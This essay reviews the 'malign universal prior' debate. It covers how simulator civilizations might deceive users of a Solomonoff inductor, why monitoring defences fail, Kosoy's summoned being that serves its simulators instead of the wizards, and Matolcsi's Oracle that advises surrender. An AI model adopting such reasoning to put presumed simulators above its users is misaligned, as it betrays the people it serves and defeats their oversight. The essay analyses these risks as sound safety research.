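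To see why, take a universe in which some events happen by chance. A program of L bits computes its laws, then reads further random bits to settle each chance event. All the possible histories together have a weight of 2^(−L). If the civilization intervenes in a thousandth of them, those histories have a total weight of

2^(−L) / 1000 ≈ 2^(−(L + 10)).

In a deterministic universe, the inhabitants either intervene or they don't. The same calculation then applies to a group of equally simple universes if one in a thousand contains a civilization that intervenes.

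Ten bits are very few compared with the million bytes of observations that Xu expects an inductor to have. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* objects that this is the wrong comparison, because a program for a lawful universe can be much shorter than the raw data it predicts. Xu replies that the million bytes already refer to the shortest description.

But most of those bits don't separate the simulators from their competitors, since any program that predicts the data has to single out that data somehow. Cohen therefore warns against treating 10 bits as negligible before comparing the programs. Cohen first estimated that the simulators were 66 bits behind a program that picks out important decisions directly, then reduced the gap to 51. The decision to shape predictions accounts for only 20 of those 51 bits. Even if every civilization wanted to intervene, the direct program would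 still be 31 bits shorter and have about two billion times as much weight.

Christiano thinks the simulators are far ahead, so a shortage of willing civilizations would make little difference on that view either. The shortage could decide the outcome if the two kinds of program were within about 10 to 30 bits of each other, since 10 bits corresponds to about one civilization in a thousand being willing and 30 bits to about one in a billion.

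Xu remarks that the argument is closer to an existence claim than to a claim about all civilizations. That fits this accounting, since one willing civilization can be enough. But its universe also has to be simple compared with the other programs that predict equally well, and the rarer willing civilizations are, the more complex the simplest universe containing one tends to be. Suppose the number of inhabited universes roughly doubles with each extra bit of program length. If one in a thousand contains a willing civilization, we have to look through about a thousand to find one, so the simplest universe with a willing civilization is about 10 bits more complex than the simplest inhabited one. If only one in 10^30 does, the difference is about 100 bits. Among infinitely many universes, a willing civilization almost certainly exists, but its universe may have too little weight to affect anyone's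 predictions.

### Whether a minor goal leads to action

Christiano's bits measure the chance that a civilization acts. That chance isn't necessarily one in a thousand if one person in a thousand cares about other universes, or if everybody gives other universes a thousandth of their concern.

Cohen's objection that reasonable agents don't gamble on a minor goal in this way can be made exact. Suppose an agent's utility function is

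U = c₁U₁ + c₂U₂,

where U₁ is the value of influencing other universes, U₂ is everything else, and c₁ and c₂ are their weights. To get from a 1% concern to a 1% chance of action, we would need something like

P(a | U) ≥ c₁/(c₁ + c₂) × P(a | U₁).

An agent that gives a goal 1% of its concern would have to take action a at least 1% as often as an agent with only that goal. Cohen calls this an unusual model of agency, even with a large margin for error.

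Cohen also gives an example about uncertain facts, in which one slot machine always pays 0.9 and another is equally likely to pay 0 or 1. A sensible gambler takes the 0.9 and does not toss a coin to decide whether to believe that the second machine pays 1. Guessing can be worthwhile if it teaches the gambler something, but the simulators never find out whether their attempt worked. More broadly, Cohen objects that Christiano repeatedly replaces reasonable behaviour with a lucky guess and assigns it a penalty of only a few bits. If that happens at every step, the civilization's goals explain very little of what it does.

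Cohen seems right that the inequality is not a general law. But an agent with a minor goal may also act on it far more often than the inequality requires. In the invented case, an agent that gives 99% of its concern to its home universe and 1% to the target has a caring weight of about 0.01, 10,000 times the break-even weight. It will make the attempt every time, because the attempt uses only a trillionth of its resources. An agent with a weight of 10^(−7) will never make it. Whether agents like these act depends on whether their weight is above or below break-even, not on chance.

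### Why simulators might randomize on purpose

Christiano treats randomizing as only one of the simulators' options, so they can achieve at least as much as randomizing would allow. He expects them to do many orders of magnitude better by using many output channels at once and ignoring those that could never produce anything interesting.

Cohen argues that if the simulators know too little about their output channel for even the best strategy to work, randomizing won't work either. Christiano's reply therefore answers the objection about motives, but it doesn't show that the simulators have much influence, because that also depends on the dispute about channels.

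Cohen's second doubt about randomizing is that it reduces the benefit as much as the cost. If a $100 pair of shoes is too expensive for you, you could buy them with a probability of 1%. You would spend only $1 on average, but have only a 1% chance of getting the shoes.

Christiano answers that influence over a prediction does not shrink in this way. Suppose the simulators' programs have 1,000 times the weight of the honest ones. They then control 99.9% of the prediction. If the simulators act only half as often, their programs have 500 times the weight and still control 99.8%. In general, if they have A times the honest weight when they always act, and they act with probability q, their share of the prediction is

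qA / (1 + qA).

If A is a million, acting one time in a thousand still gives them 99.9%, and they give up only a thousandth as much on average. In the invented case, this would lower the break-even weight from 10^(−6) to about 10^(−9), so a civilization could find the scheme worthwhile even if it cared a thousand times less about the target.

The saving depends on the simulators having a large lead. If they and the honest programs have equal weight, acting one time in a thousand reduces the simulators' share from a half to about a thousandth, so Cohen's shoes are a good comparison in that case. Christiano also notes that the saving could disappear if other civilizations were competing for the same prediction. The saving also requires the inductor to take account of the simulators' policy, which it might do if they committed to it early or behaved predictably enough. But anyone who thinks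 the simulators are X bits ahead and still expects the honest programs to win has to explain why the simulators would not act in even a fraction 2^(−X) of worlds.

### The other 999

The inhabitants of a civilization can want different things, and Cohen's other reply concerns those who don't care about influencing the universal prior. Suppose one inhabitant in a thousand does care. Christiano imagines that these people would need only a few especially simple regions of space, from which a program would be likely to read its output, and everyone else could carry on as usual.

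Cohen doubts that the important regions would be so uneventful. If an output came from a simple corner of the universe, a much simpler program could probably produce the same output without computing the rest. The inhabitants should therefore expect a program that remains after the conditioning to read the complicated parts of their world, such as the development of their society. The 999 have strong views about those parts and probably would not let a few eccentrics reshape them. Even a simple region could be a problem, because people might give it "special pseudo-spiritual significance", as Christiano concedes.

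The 999 might also fear that a deliberate error would end their world, if they believe that somebody simulates them only as long as their output matches a stream of data. Cohen expects far more support for keeping the simulation going than for ending it at exactly the right moment in the hope of changing something elsewhere. Cohen therefore guesses that of every 32 civilizations that try to influence their output, 31 do so to survive and only one goes on to deceive, which accounts for 5 of the 20 bits for motive.

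Christiano thinks this fear rests on bad metaphysics. He argues that the inhabitants exist in infinitely many programs that compute the same universe but print different outputs. A wrong bit makes the inductor reject some of those programs, but the inhabitants still exist in all the others. This is a good answer for people who accept that view of their own existence, but it wouldn't reassure those who think they live in one particular running computer, and they may be the majority.

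Xu offers a different reason to think that a minority could succeed in this. A commenter doubted that influencing other universes would be a high priority for anyone, even altruists. Xu replied that it was on his own list, though not high on it, and that he expected beings who control most of their universe to "get around to most of the things" on theirs. A civilization with billions of years and hardly any rivals can carry out many projects that few people care about. This argument works if the only obstacle is a lack of attention, but not if the other 999 are opposed.

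### Votes, budgets and bargains

Suppose first that the civilization decides by majority vote. If one person in a thousand gives the target a caring weight of 1 and everyone else gives it zero, the concerned group loses however strongly it feels. If everyone instead gives the target a weight of one in a thousand, the total concern is the same, but the vote in the invented case is unanimously in favor, because that weight is a thousand times the break-even point. Under majority rule, faint concern that everyone shares is therefore much more effective than strong concern among a few. If concerned majorities are rare, Christiano's accounting applies directly. One such majority per thousand civilizations adds 10 bits.

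Now suppose that each faction gets a share of the resources and can use it as it likes. One attempt in the invented case takes a trillionth of the home universe, so a faction with that share can make one attempt. If everybody has an equal share, a faction made up of one person in every billion can make a thousand. The civilization then intervenes with certainty, so the rarity of the motive adds no bits to the penalty in the prior.

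Resources are not enough if the faction needs a place that others own or revere. The faction is also vulnerable to sabotage, because its string has to match every bit of the inductor's data, and an opponent who changes a single bit makes that channel useless. A few people who object to deceiving strangers could spoil a project that took billions of years to prepare, unless the law protected what the faction built. Using many channels would make sabotage harder.

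The faction can bargain for the others' consent, just as it could for their work. If it values the target as much as home, it would be willing to offer up to about a millionth of the home universe's value. If the others think the attempt has a chance r of destroying everything they value, they will want compensation worth at least r of the home universe. A deal is possible if r is less than about one in a million and the faction owns enough to compensate them. A faction that owned only a billionth of the universe could not compensate them for a risk greater than about one in a billion.

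People who care about other universes may still disagree about what to write. A commenter on Xu's post thought the most likely result was "an intergalactic war over what string to output". Xu considered war unlikely, partly because agents with different goals could trade. Ten factions within one civilization could divide the targets among themselves, or draw lots for each one. Drawing lots would reduce each faction's weight at a given target by a factor of ten, or a little over 3 bits. That would surely be better for every faction than a war. Christiano expects rival civilizations to make similar bargains early in their histories and then use only enough resources to keep their combined lead over honest programs.

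The share that would have to care depends on how the civilization makes decisions. Under majority rule, about half must care, although each person's concern can be tiny. If people have protected budgets, one person in a trillion could be enough. With bargaining, the share depends mainly on how much the others object.

### Whose values reach the target

Civilizations that intervene are more likely than others to hold values that favor intervening, so even rare values can account for most interventions. Suppose one civilization in 1,000 has universe-spanning values and all of these intervene, while one in 100,000 of the rest intervenes for unrelated reasons. Out of a million civilizations, 1,000 would intervene because of their values and about 10 for other reasons, so values held by 0.1% of civilizations would account for 99% of the interventions.

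The selection also favours scope-sensitive values, under which a larger amount of good matters more than a smaller one. Agents who put a low cap on how much the total good across all universes can matter will be rarer among those who intervene, because small risks or scruples are enough to deter them.

The same selection happens inside each civilization. If a faction bargains with its neighbours for permission, those with purely local values will ask for something at home and won't mind what the string contains. The string will then reflect only the faction's values. Even if a survey found that 99.9% of a civilization's people care only about their own world, we would learn almost nothing from it about what the inductor's users should expect.

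Resources may also limit which civilizations have influence. *Our Reality* argues that we are more likely to be in a simulation run by someone who makes many of them, such as a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips and might control thousands of galaxies. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi explains why the number of simulations matters less under the universal prior. A civilization that runs just one simulation can have a great deal of influence if its universe has simple laws and the simulation is in a place that is easy to describe. It could have more influence than a huge empire in a more complicated universe.

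In principle, an inductor's users could try to work out what the simulators want. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls this kind of study "metacosmology" in a review below Xu's post. Kosoy tells a story about seven wizards who summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not something else, so it studies the distribution of universes with simple laws, the minds that arise in them and the civilizations those minds build. It can't predict any of these universes in detail, but it can estimate some averages. It finds that many civilizations would want to simulate somebody in exactly its position, concludes that one of them has done so, and sets out to fulfil its simulators' wishes instead of the wizards'.

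Another commenter could not imagine being more than 95% confident in an argument of this kind. Kosoy answered that this was because nobody knows metacosmology yet, and that the theory would be much more convincing if it explained the precise values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. That would be impressive evidence, but so far it is hypothetical.

Matolcsi's truthful oracle uses similar reasoning. It finds that human values are rather unusual and that a rival alien species' values are probably more common among simulators, so it gives an answer that favours the aliens. A commenter on Matolcsi's post objects that being in a simulation is equal evidence for almost every set of values, because nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire the computing power needed to simulate you.

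For two possible sets of values, v and u, the odds after learning that one is in a simulation are

P(v | simulated) / P(u | simulated) = [P(v) / P(u)] × [P(simulated | v) / P(simulated | u)].

If the commenter is right, the last ratio is 1 and the odds stay as they were. But the odds may not have been even to begin with. If evolution produces a love of children much more often than a love of paperclips, someone who had studied enough simple universes would already know that. The commenter doubts that any amount of computing could reveal the distribution of values in general, or that this distribution is even well defined. Matolcsi agrees that the oracle's conclusion is speculative but expects a superintelligent AI to learn something about the distribution. He thinks any information at all is enough for the argument.

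The objection is also weaker for intervention than for simulation in general. Agents with almost any goal might run simulations, but agents with purely local values have no motive of their own to change a decision in another universe. For those values, the last ratio is close to zero once we replace "simulated" with "manipulated". The objection still largely applies among universe-spanning values, though. The paperclip queen and the staple king have equally good reasons to intervene in each other's universes, so we couldn't tell from an intervention alone which of them was responsible.

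The simulators may not need anyone to identify their individual goals. Matolcsi suggests that all of them would benefit if the users handed power to an AI that estimated the distribution of simulators' values and served it. Each civilization could expect to get some part of the target universe, even if the users had never heard of that civilization. "All" seems slightly too strong, because simulators who already liked what the users were going to do might get less from their share than from leaving the users in charge.

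## Whether benevolent civilizations would intervene

Christiano's simulators who want more human flourishing have a kind motive, but intervening is still worthwhile for them only if w × p × V > C. An altruist who cares about the target universe as much as their own has the same reason to intervene as the queen who wants paperclips everywhere, if the chance, prize and cost are the same for both.

Benevolence can still affect V, because kind people may approve of what the target's inhabitants were going to do anyway. But they would have to approve of nearly all of it. In the invented case, with w = 1, an attempt is worthwhile whenever

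V > C / p = 10^(−12) / 10^(−6) = 10^(−6).

The simulators would therefore leave the inhabitants alone only if steering them would add less than a millionth of the home universe's value. Even close friends who were each given a universe would probably use them differently enough to exceed that threshold. What the simulators mean by doing good determines how large V is and whether deception is the way to get it.

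### Four kinds of benevolence

Some civilizations would promote their own idea of a good life. Oesterheld discusses AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one small part could ruin the result. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind with every human value except the desire for variety might fill the universe with one excellent experience, repeated forever. If values are this fragile, nearly every stranger's future will look almost worthless to the simulators, and they will have about as much reason to steer decent people as to steer paperclip makers. Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates, since a repetitive happy world is still far better than a miserable one. But even if the inhabitants would achieve 90% of what the simulators want, the missing 10% is 100,000 times the threshold.

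Doubt about what is good would rarely stop such a civilization. If acting on mistaken values does as much harm as acting on correct ones does good, this doubt reduces the expected gain in the same way as the risk of pushing in the wrong direction. With V = 1, the attempt remains worthwhile until the probability of being right falls to 0.5000005, just above the 0.5 that represents complete doubt.

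Other civilizations would try to serve the inhabitants' own preferences. V is close to zero if the inhabitants know what they want and have good predictions, but it is larger when they are about to make a mistake. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a thirsty woman asks for a glass of water without knowing that it is poisoned. Most people would refuse to give it to her because she would not want to drink it if she knew.

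An accurate prediction would be enough to save her, and to prevent most other mistakes that come from ignorance. Deception would help only people who would misuse the truth. For example, a nation might start a war after an accurate prediction of victory, then spend centuries regretting it. Simulators could prevent the war by falsely predicting defeat, and might say that the nation would have wanted this on reflection.

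However, reflection can lead to more than one conclusion. Oesterheld warns that some moral arguments are tricks, and that the order in which people hear arguments can determine which position they settle on and then refuse to leave. Simulators who choose the order can therefore influence the conclusion enough to determine it, so they could start out wanting to serve the inhabitants and end up promoting their own idea of the good while calling it the inhabitants' own.

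Intervention is easier to justify when the inhabitants face disaster. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* considers people who expect to build an AI that will destroy them. Listening to signals from aliens would normally be unwise, but these people have little to lose, and a friendly alien AI might be their only hope. Simulators who found an inductor's users in that position could reasonably assume the users would accept help.

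A civilization that put preventing suffering above everything else would give less weight to what the inhabitants wanted. It would look for targets whose futures contained a lot of suffering and steer them towards futures with less. It might try to stop a mostly happy society from spreading to other stars if a small fraction of its descendants would be miserable.

But this civilization has a problem that the paperclip queen does not. If the simulators need an exact history of the target, and simulated people can suffer, computing that history repeats all the suffering in it. Call this amount S, and let F be the future suffering that success would prevent. With equal weights on both universes, the attempt reduces expected suffering only if

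p × F > S.

If p is one in a million, F must be more than a million times S. That could be true of a species about to settle billions of galaxies, but probably not of one that will stay on its own planet. A rough simulation without minds in it would avoid the problem if it predicted the data well enough.

Some civilizations might help only by predicting accurately. Christiano suspects that a fraction of simulators would "play it straight" indefinitely, though he expects most to have some agenda. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu suggests that agents who only want to predict well could do best on unimportant decisions, which others have little reason to influence. These agents could concentrate on the inductors that give their universe the most weight, and so outperform other programs in the long run.

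If honest programs already dominate an inductor's predictions, benevolent simulators gain almost nothing by agreeing with them. Intervening becomes valuable when someone else is trying to deceive the inductor's users.

Simulators committed to accuracy can still have a choice about what to predict. One commenter on Matolcsi's post about the truthful oracle warns that its prophecies could be self-fulfilling. If a trusted oracle says a bank will fail, people withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it says the bank will survive, they leave their money there and it survives. Either prediction would be accurate, so simulators who care only about accuracy could make either one, while benevolent simulators would presumably save the bank by predicting that it will survive.

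### Rules against deception and interference

A strict rule against deception would prevent most of these schemes, but a civilization would have to decide what the rule covers. In Matolcsi's story, the oracle expects the President to approve of surrendering to the aliens, because the simulators would make this happen in their simulations. The simulators need not state anything false. They make the prediction true in their simulations, although it is false where the real humans live. A rule against lying might therefore allow the scheme, but a rule against deliberately causing false beliefs would forbid it.

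A civilization that objected to deception but not to influence could offer the kind of fair deal that Matolcsi welcomes in the comments on *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) describes how a powerful civilization could openly influence people elsewhere by making what happens in its own region depend on how they behave. If they care about that region and understand the arrangement, they have a reason to behave as the civilization would like.

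Simulators might have a rule against interfering with a target universe, which they would follow however large p or V was. Bostrom describes a similar case in which parents hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that guaranteed this choice, but they might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks distant civilizations may share norms of this kind. He calls the idea acausal normalcy and suggests that many of the norms would concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, which others should cross only with consent. Two of his examples fit the simulators closely. If you open your mind to someone's influence, they should give you true and helpful beliefs. And civilizations that have no causal contact with us should get our consent "in some fashion" before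 they invade our surroundings with copies of themselves.

People who consult an inductor open their minds in roughly this sense, because they ask for a prediction that they intend to believe. The first norm would let benevolent simulators supply an accurate prediction. The second would stop Xu's simulators from writing themselves into existence in the target without permission. The simulators might seek permission by explaining the plan to simulated copies of the users and asking for their approval. But the answer could depend on how the simulators explained the plan, which raises Oesterheld's worry about the order of arguments again.

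It may seem impossible for civilizations that never communicate to agree on anything. If each has to simulate the other simulating it, the process never ends. Critch proposes that they reason about each other instead, and appeals to a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x mean "these civilizations keep the norm", and let ☐x mean that x is provable. Suppose one can prove that they keep the norm if the following is provable: a proof that they keep it would ensure that they do. In symbols, this assumption is ☐(☐x → x) → x. Six lines then establish x:

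1. x → (☐x → x), by ordinary logic.
2. ☐x → ☐(☐x → x), from line 1 and the rules for provability.
3. ☐(☐x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ☐x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ☐(☐x → x), because line 4 is now proved.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

So civilizations that are each disposed to cooperate if the others do can end up cooperating without an infinite regress. But the proof works for any x, including "these civilizations divide up everybody's inductors". The case for non-interference has to come from Critch's claim about boundaries. He finds the claim plausible because living things depend on boundaries, but he leaves the full argument for another occasion. He also strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey such norms automatically. One reader objects that the more powerful a civilization is, the less it has to gain from cooperating. Simulators who control their own universe and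 have nothing to fear from the target may follow the norm only if they sincerely value it.

Matolcsi suggests relying on a similar presumption, that it is generally good if agents try to pursue their goals, because people who don't know who else exists can hardly work out how their choices affect the multiverse. Matolcsi adds that it is probably good to lie and backstab less and to be merciful towards the weak, since similar agents elsewhere may then do the same.

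This assumption seems sensible for us, but it protects the inductor's users less than one might hope. Matolcsi intends it for "confused mortals" and expects wiser civilizations to negotiate over values in detail. Christiano's simulators have studied astronomical numbers of civilizations, so they are largely free of the ignorance that supports the assumption. They also have goals of their own, some of which concern the target.

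### Whether restraint leaves the field to others

A scrupulous civilization has to consider who will influence the prediction if it abstains. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* argues that civilizations that abstain hardly matter, because each one that acts can run an enormous number of simulations. The number of simulations matters less under the universal prior, but abstaining could still leave the predictions to others. Christiano expects civilizations to keep joining in as long as there is influence to gain, until manipulators make up a large majority of the prior's weight. If so, others will tend to take any influence that a benevolent civilization gives up.

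Suppose unscrupulous simulators have 1,000 times the weight of the honest programs, and so control 99.9% of the prediction. A benevolent civilization with the same weight as the unscrupulous one could respond by predicting accurately. Its weight would be added to that of the honest programs, and the accurate prediction would get

(1 + 1,000) / (1 + 1,000 + 1,000) ≈ 50.02%.

If the users act on whichever prediction is more likely, this is just enough to defeat the manipulation, and the benevolent civilization has deceived nobody. With only 10 times the weight of the honest programs, it would raise the accurate prediction's share from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the users would still do what the manipulators wanted.

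Defence of this kind is unlikely to deter the manipulators. In the hypothetical case, an attempt has an expected gain worth a million times the resources it uses. Halving the chance of success would still leave a gain of 500,000 times those resources, so the manipulators would keep trying. The defenders therefore have to be strong enough to win at the moment of decision.

Benevolent civilizations could also try to steer an inductor's users, but this is harder to justify as defence because every civilization can claim that its rivals are worse. If all those that reason this way start steering, they create the contest they feared. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* calls such a contest "simulation warfare", in which civilizations use part of their resources to guess an inductor's data and build inductors that receive it. If all the defenders predict accurately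 instead, their efforts add up. This gives them a strong reason to prefer accuracy if they treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose.

Bostrom notes that when countries are in conflict, outsiders can help both sides by providing humanitarian aid or proposing a settlement, but clumsy meddling can do harm and draw the outsiders into the fight. Benevolent simulators might face this danger if their rivals could retaliate, for instance by targeting inductors in the simulators' home universe.

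How much rivals matter depends on what the civilization wants. One that promotes its own idea of the good has a reason to intervene even without rivals, so only a firm rule about what means it may use would restrain it. One that serves the inhabitants' preferences would usually leave the inhabitants alone, but rivals give it a reason to protect the accurate prediction. One that helps only by predicting accurately has a reason to intervene if it has rivals and enough weight to change the outcome.

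A civilization devoted to preventing suffering would be a less reliable ally. It would oppose rivals likely to create miserable minds, but it might not stop the paperclip queen, since paperclips don't suffer. It might even prefer her plans to those of the inhabitants.

### Agreeing on compromise values

Christiano expects the civilizations that intervene to reach an agreement and use their influence to serve compromise values, though he acknowledges that this is a minority view. Oesterheld's account of cooperation without contact suggests what such an agreement might look like. Every participant adopts the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions,

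U = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

and chooses whatever makes U largest, even when another choice would be better by its own standards. Oesterheld argues that the weights should give all participants the same gains from the arrangement.

One of his examples shows why a benevolent civilization might join. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little is left. She can reduce it slightly, which is worth 1 to her, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents with other values. Elsewhere, an art lover has plenty of art and could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If they reason alike and each helps the other's cause, both get 100 instead of 1. Simulators could make the same exchange when they choose how to steer their targets.

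This cooperation could also include the people in the target universe. Oesterheld argues that participants should help others who reason in this way even if those others can never help them in return, because the same policy leads somebody else to help the participants. Cooperation at a distance usually has to focus on universe-wide values, as *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* does, since one can rarely affect the places distant strangers care about most. An inductor is an exception because it lets the simulators affect the users' own world, so even a user's purely local wishes could count. But users who did not reason in this way would have a weaker claim to help.

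Xu describes a "hail mary" that Christiano proposed for a desperate humanity, in which people use the universal prior to set the goals that will control their entire future. Simulators would compete to influence this decision, but if they compromised, human values might get only a fraction of the future. If value is linear in resources, people should accept a fraction f in place of their own chance s of a good future only if f is greater than s. A 1% share would be better than a one-in-a-thousand chance, but much worse for people who were likely to succeed by themselves.

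The weights are also open to dispute. Bostrom lists several ways of dividing influence among civilizations, including one vote per person, per civilization or per unit of energy, and warns against insisting on whichever seems fairest to oneself. Civilizations that cannot talk to each other would have to settle on the same method by reasoning alone. This is a good reason to share Christiano's doubts about how many people will agree with him.

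If the civilizations did converge, they might agree to leave inductors alone, but only if enough of them cared about non-interference. Suppose 100 civilizations have equal weights. Steering a target is worth v to each of 90 of them, and each of the other 10 considers it as bad as losing d. The total is 90v − 10d, so the compromise is to steer unless d is more than nine times v. Objectors with an absolute rule against steering could not accept this trade at any weight, so they would have to stay out of the agreement, and the other 90 would then have no reason to hold back.

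## Whether well-meant intervention would still be dangerous

Even if kind simulators changed a prediction for good reasons, the people who consulted the inductor would still end up with a false belief about their own world, and they might use that belief for purposes the simulators never considered.

Cohen gives an innocent example in the discussion under *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*. The inhabitants of a program might reward the virtuous people around them so that people who read the program's output come to believe that virtue pays. If this works and an inductor predicts that honest merchants will prosper, merchants in the target universe may become more honest, as the simulators hoped. But a bank there might also stop asking merchants for collateral, and lose its depositors' savings when some merchants go bankrupt.

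To avoid such accidents, simulators would have to work out everything people would do with the prediction. A commenter on *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* points out that manipulation requires much less. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of it. That seems right about gaining influence, but the same expert might have no idea how the resulting policy will turn out over the next century. Simulators who plan to replace the inhabitants with copies of themselves have an easier job than kind ones, because they don't need to know how the inhabitants would live with the result. Kind simulators also can't correct their mistakes, since in Christiano's story they never get any feedback.

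Even well-informed simulators may want something that the users don't. For example, simulators devoted to preventing suffering might keep a society from settling other stars by falsely predicting that its ships will fail. The simulators may be pleased with the result, but the society would lose nearly everything it hoped to achieve, just as it would if a rival had deceived it to take the stars for itself.

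### When simulators push towards the truth

Some simulators will want the users to believe something that happens to be true. This can still be dangerous, because the prediction may then depend almost entirely on what simulators want.

Suppose the users ask whether a new medicine is safe. Honest programs have a total weight of 1 and divide it according to the evidence. Simulators who want people to take the medicine have a weight of 300, and simulators who want people to avoid it have a weight of 200. If the evidence gives the medicine a 90% chance of being safe, the inductor's figure is

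(300 + 0.9) / (300 + 200 + 1) ≈ 60.1%.

If the evidence gives it only a 10% chance, the figure is

(300 + 0.1) / (300 + 200 + 1) ≈ 59.9%.

The users would see nearly the same number for a good medicine as for a probable poison. If the medicine is safe, the larger group of simulators has raised the probability assigned to the truth. But the users have learned almost nothing about the medicine, because the number mostly reflects how much weight each group has.

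In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu considers the objection that simulators with opposite aims should cancel out, and replies that one simple universe might dominate any given decision. But even if the two groups were equally strong, the inductor would not return to the answer it would have given without them. With a weight of 250 on each side, it would give each medicine about 50%.

Prediction markets may have a milder version of this problem. A commenter on Matolcsi's post about the truthful oracle notes that if a government bases important decisions on a market's odds, some bettors will care about the decision as well as their profits. They may then accept a loss to move the odds.

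Something can be important to predict without there being a short honest program for it, meaning one that computes it without any simulators. The camera that guides a robot, for example, is no easier to locate than any other object of its size on Earth, however much depends on what it records. In other cases, many people may need to predict something for a simple reason, and that reason may make a short honest program possible.

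Simulators who value accuracy for its own sake would be more useful, because their predictions would change with the evidence. But the users would be relying on a motive they could not check.

### Why a good record proves so little

Benevolent and hostile simulators both match the inductor's data until they deviate, so correct predictions don't change their relative weight. If hostile simulators start with four times the weight of benevolent ones, they still have four times the weight after a million correct predictions.

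One reviewer of Xu's post hopes that enough data would remove the influence of both. In any computable world, an inductor with unlimited data eventually predicts as well as the best program, so simulators who keep giving up accuracy for influence must eventually lose that influence. The reviewer adds that nobody can calculate how much data is enough, and that the guarantee can fail when the world depends on the inductor's own output. The world depends on that output whenever somebody acts on a prediction.

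Another commenter replies that simulators could predict accurately wherever the users get feedback, and deviate only on important decisions where they don't. The discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests they could easily do this by making false predictions about options that nobody is likely to choose. If an inductor predicts that a vaccination programme will end in disaster, the users cancel the programme and never discover the error, so the inductor's record stays perfect.

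Getting through earlier crises safely might be better evidence. Wyeth argues that a program has to specify when the simulators interfere, and that moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes. An inductor should therefore eventually learn that it is not in such a simulation, although Wyeth expects this to take many years. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, thinks the simulators could avoid this loss of weight by stopping each simulation soon after interfering and using the computers to start another from an untouched copy of the target's history.

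The users could also act only when the leading programs agree, and otherwise decide for themselves. Kosoy discusses such confidence thresholds below Xu's post and warns that a system that stopped at every small disagreement would always stop. Another participant points out that the method fails once manipulated programs have more than 99.9999999% of the weight. An honest program would have to be within about 30 bits of its manipulated rivals for its disagreement to count. Even then, the users would learn only that somebody might be steering the prediction, not whether they meant well.

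Another defence is to make the inductor hard to target. Xu suggests choosing its programming language according to very precise historical data, so that simulators would need to run a computationally demanding simulation to find out which version of the prior the users had. This would exclude kind simulators as well as hostile ones, unless some of them could simulate precise histories with little computation.

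### The Oracle that advised surrender

Matolcsi's story in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* shows how an honest predictor could do great harm without anyone tampering with it. Humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that always tries to predict the most likely observable result of a decision. A neighbouring alien civilization demands territory, and humanity must either surrender it or go to war. People ask the Oracle how likely their President is, under each option, to approve ten years later of how they handled the crisis.

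By ordinary calculations, the humans would almost certainly win the war, and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust. The Oracle therefore expects at first that the President will be happier with war. It then considers that a civilization would need little computation to simulate an Oracle at a moment like this, because the simulation would have to include only the Oracle and what it observes. There could be millions of such simulations for every real crisis, so the Oracle concludes that it is probably in one.

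The Oracle has never seen any sign of simulators, but they might not show themselves until after the decision. It also sees a natural reason for them to simulate it. They want Oracles in real universes to reason exactly as it is reasoning now, because this would let them influence real decisions.

The Oracle then concludes that the simulators probably favour the aliens, whose values are more common than human ones. If it recommends war, they will show it a President who regrets the war, and if it recommends surrender, they will show it a President who is pleased. So the Oracle predicts that the President will approve of surrender, and the humans give up their planets.

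A poor farmer on the border, whose family the aliens have enslaved, asks the Oracle why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. He says it is surely more likely that his world is real, or that somebody simulated all of it for another purpose. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed, but it believes that nothing of him exists except the one sentence it has heard.

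The Oracle and the farmer can both reason well and still reach different conclusions, because simulators have more reason to simulate an Oracle than a farmer. Kosoy similarly argues that the godlike being the wizards summon has good reason to suspect it is in a simulation, while a milkmaid in the same world does not. People who act on an Oracle's predictions therefore adopt odds that may be wrong for them.

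### Probabilities without stakes

Matolcsi thinks the humans' bigger mistake was asking for a probability when they needed an expected value. A decision about the border affects a large part of the universe if the crisis is real, but only whatever small region the simulators have provided if it is simulated.

Suppose there are a million simulations for each real crisis, and the right decision is worth a trillionth as much in a simulation as in reality. If we count the value of the right decision in reality as 1, the simulations together are worth

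10^6 × 10^(−12) = 10^(−6).

The humans should therefore decide as if the crisis were real, even though the chance of that is only about one in a million. This means the Oracle's answer could give the correct probability and still be terrible advice.

Matolcsi adds that having the Oracle assume the humans were real would not solve the problem. Simulating everyone on Earth would still take few resources compared with those in a universe's future, so simulators could include the farmer too. He would then have the same reason as the Oracle to think he was in a simulation, but still more to lose than the Oracle if he was not.

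To get expected values, however, the humans would have to explain to the Oracle what makes a future good. They had used the President's approval because it was easy to observe. One reader proposes building an Oracle that aims to give its makers accurate answers in the real universe and ignores how it performs in simulations. Such an Oracle would be excellent, but a plain universal prior doesn't favor accuracy in the real universe over accuracy in simulations, because it weights programs only by their length.

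Wyeth used to think that heeding the simulators was "not really an attack", because if good reasoning shows that we are probably in a simulation, we should care about that too. Wyeth partly gave up this view because Solomonoff induction does not assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under its prior, the data could come from the inside of a star. Data from sensors attached to a predictor are therefore surprising under that prior, and simulators who care about predictors would explain them. The people who built the inductor don't need this explanation, because they already know why it has sensors.

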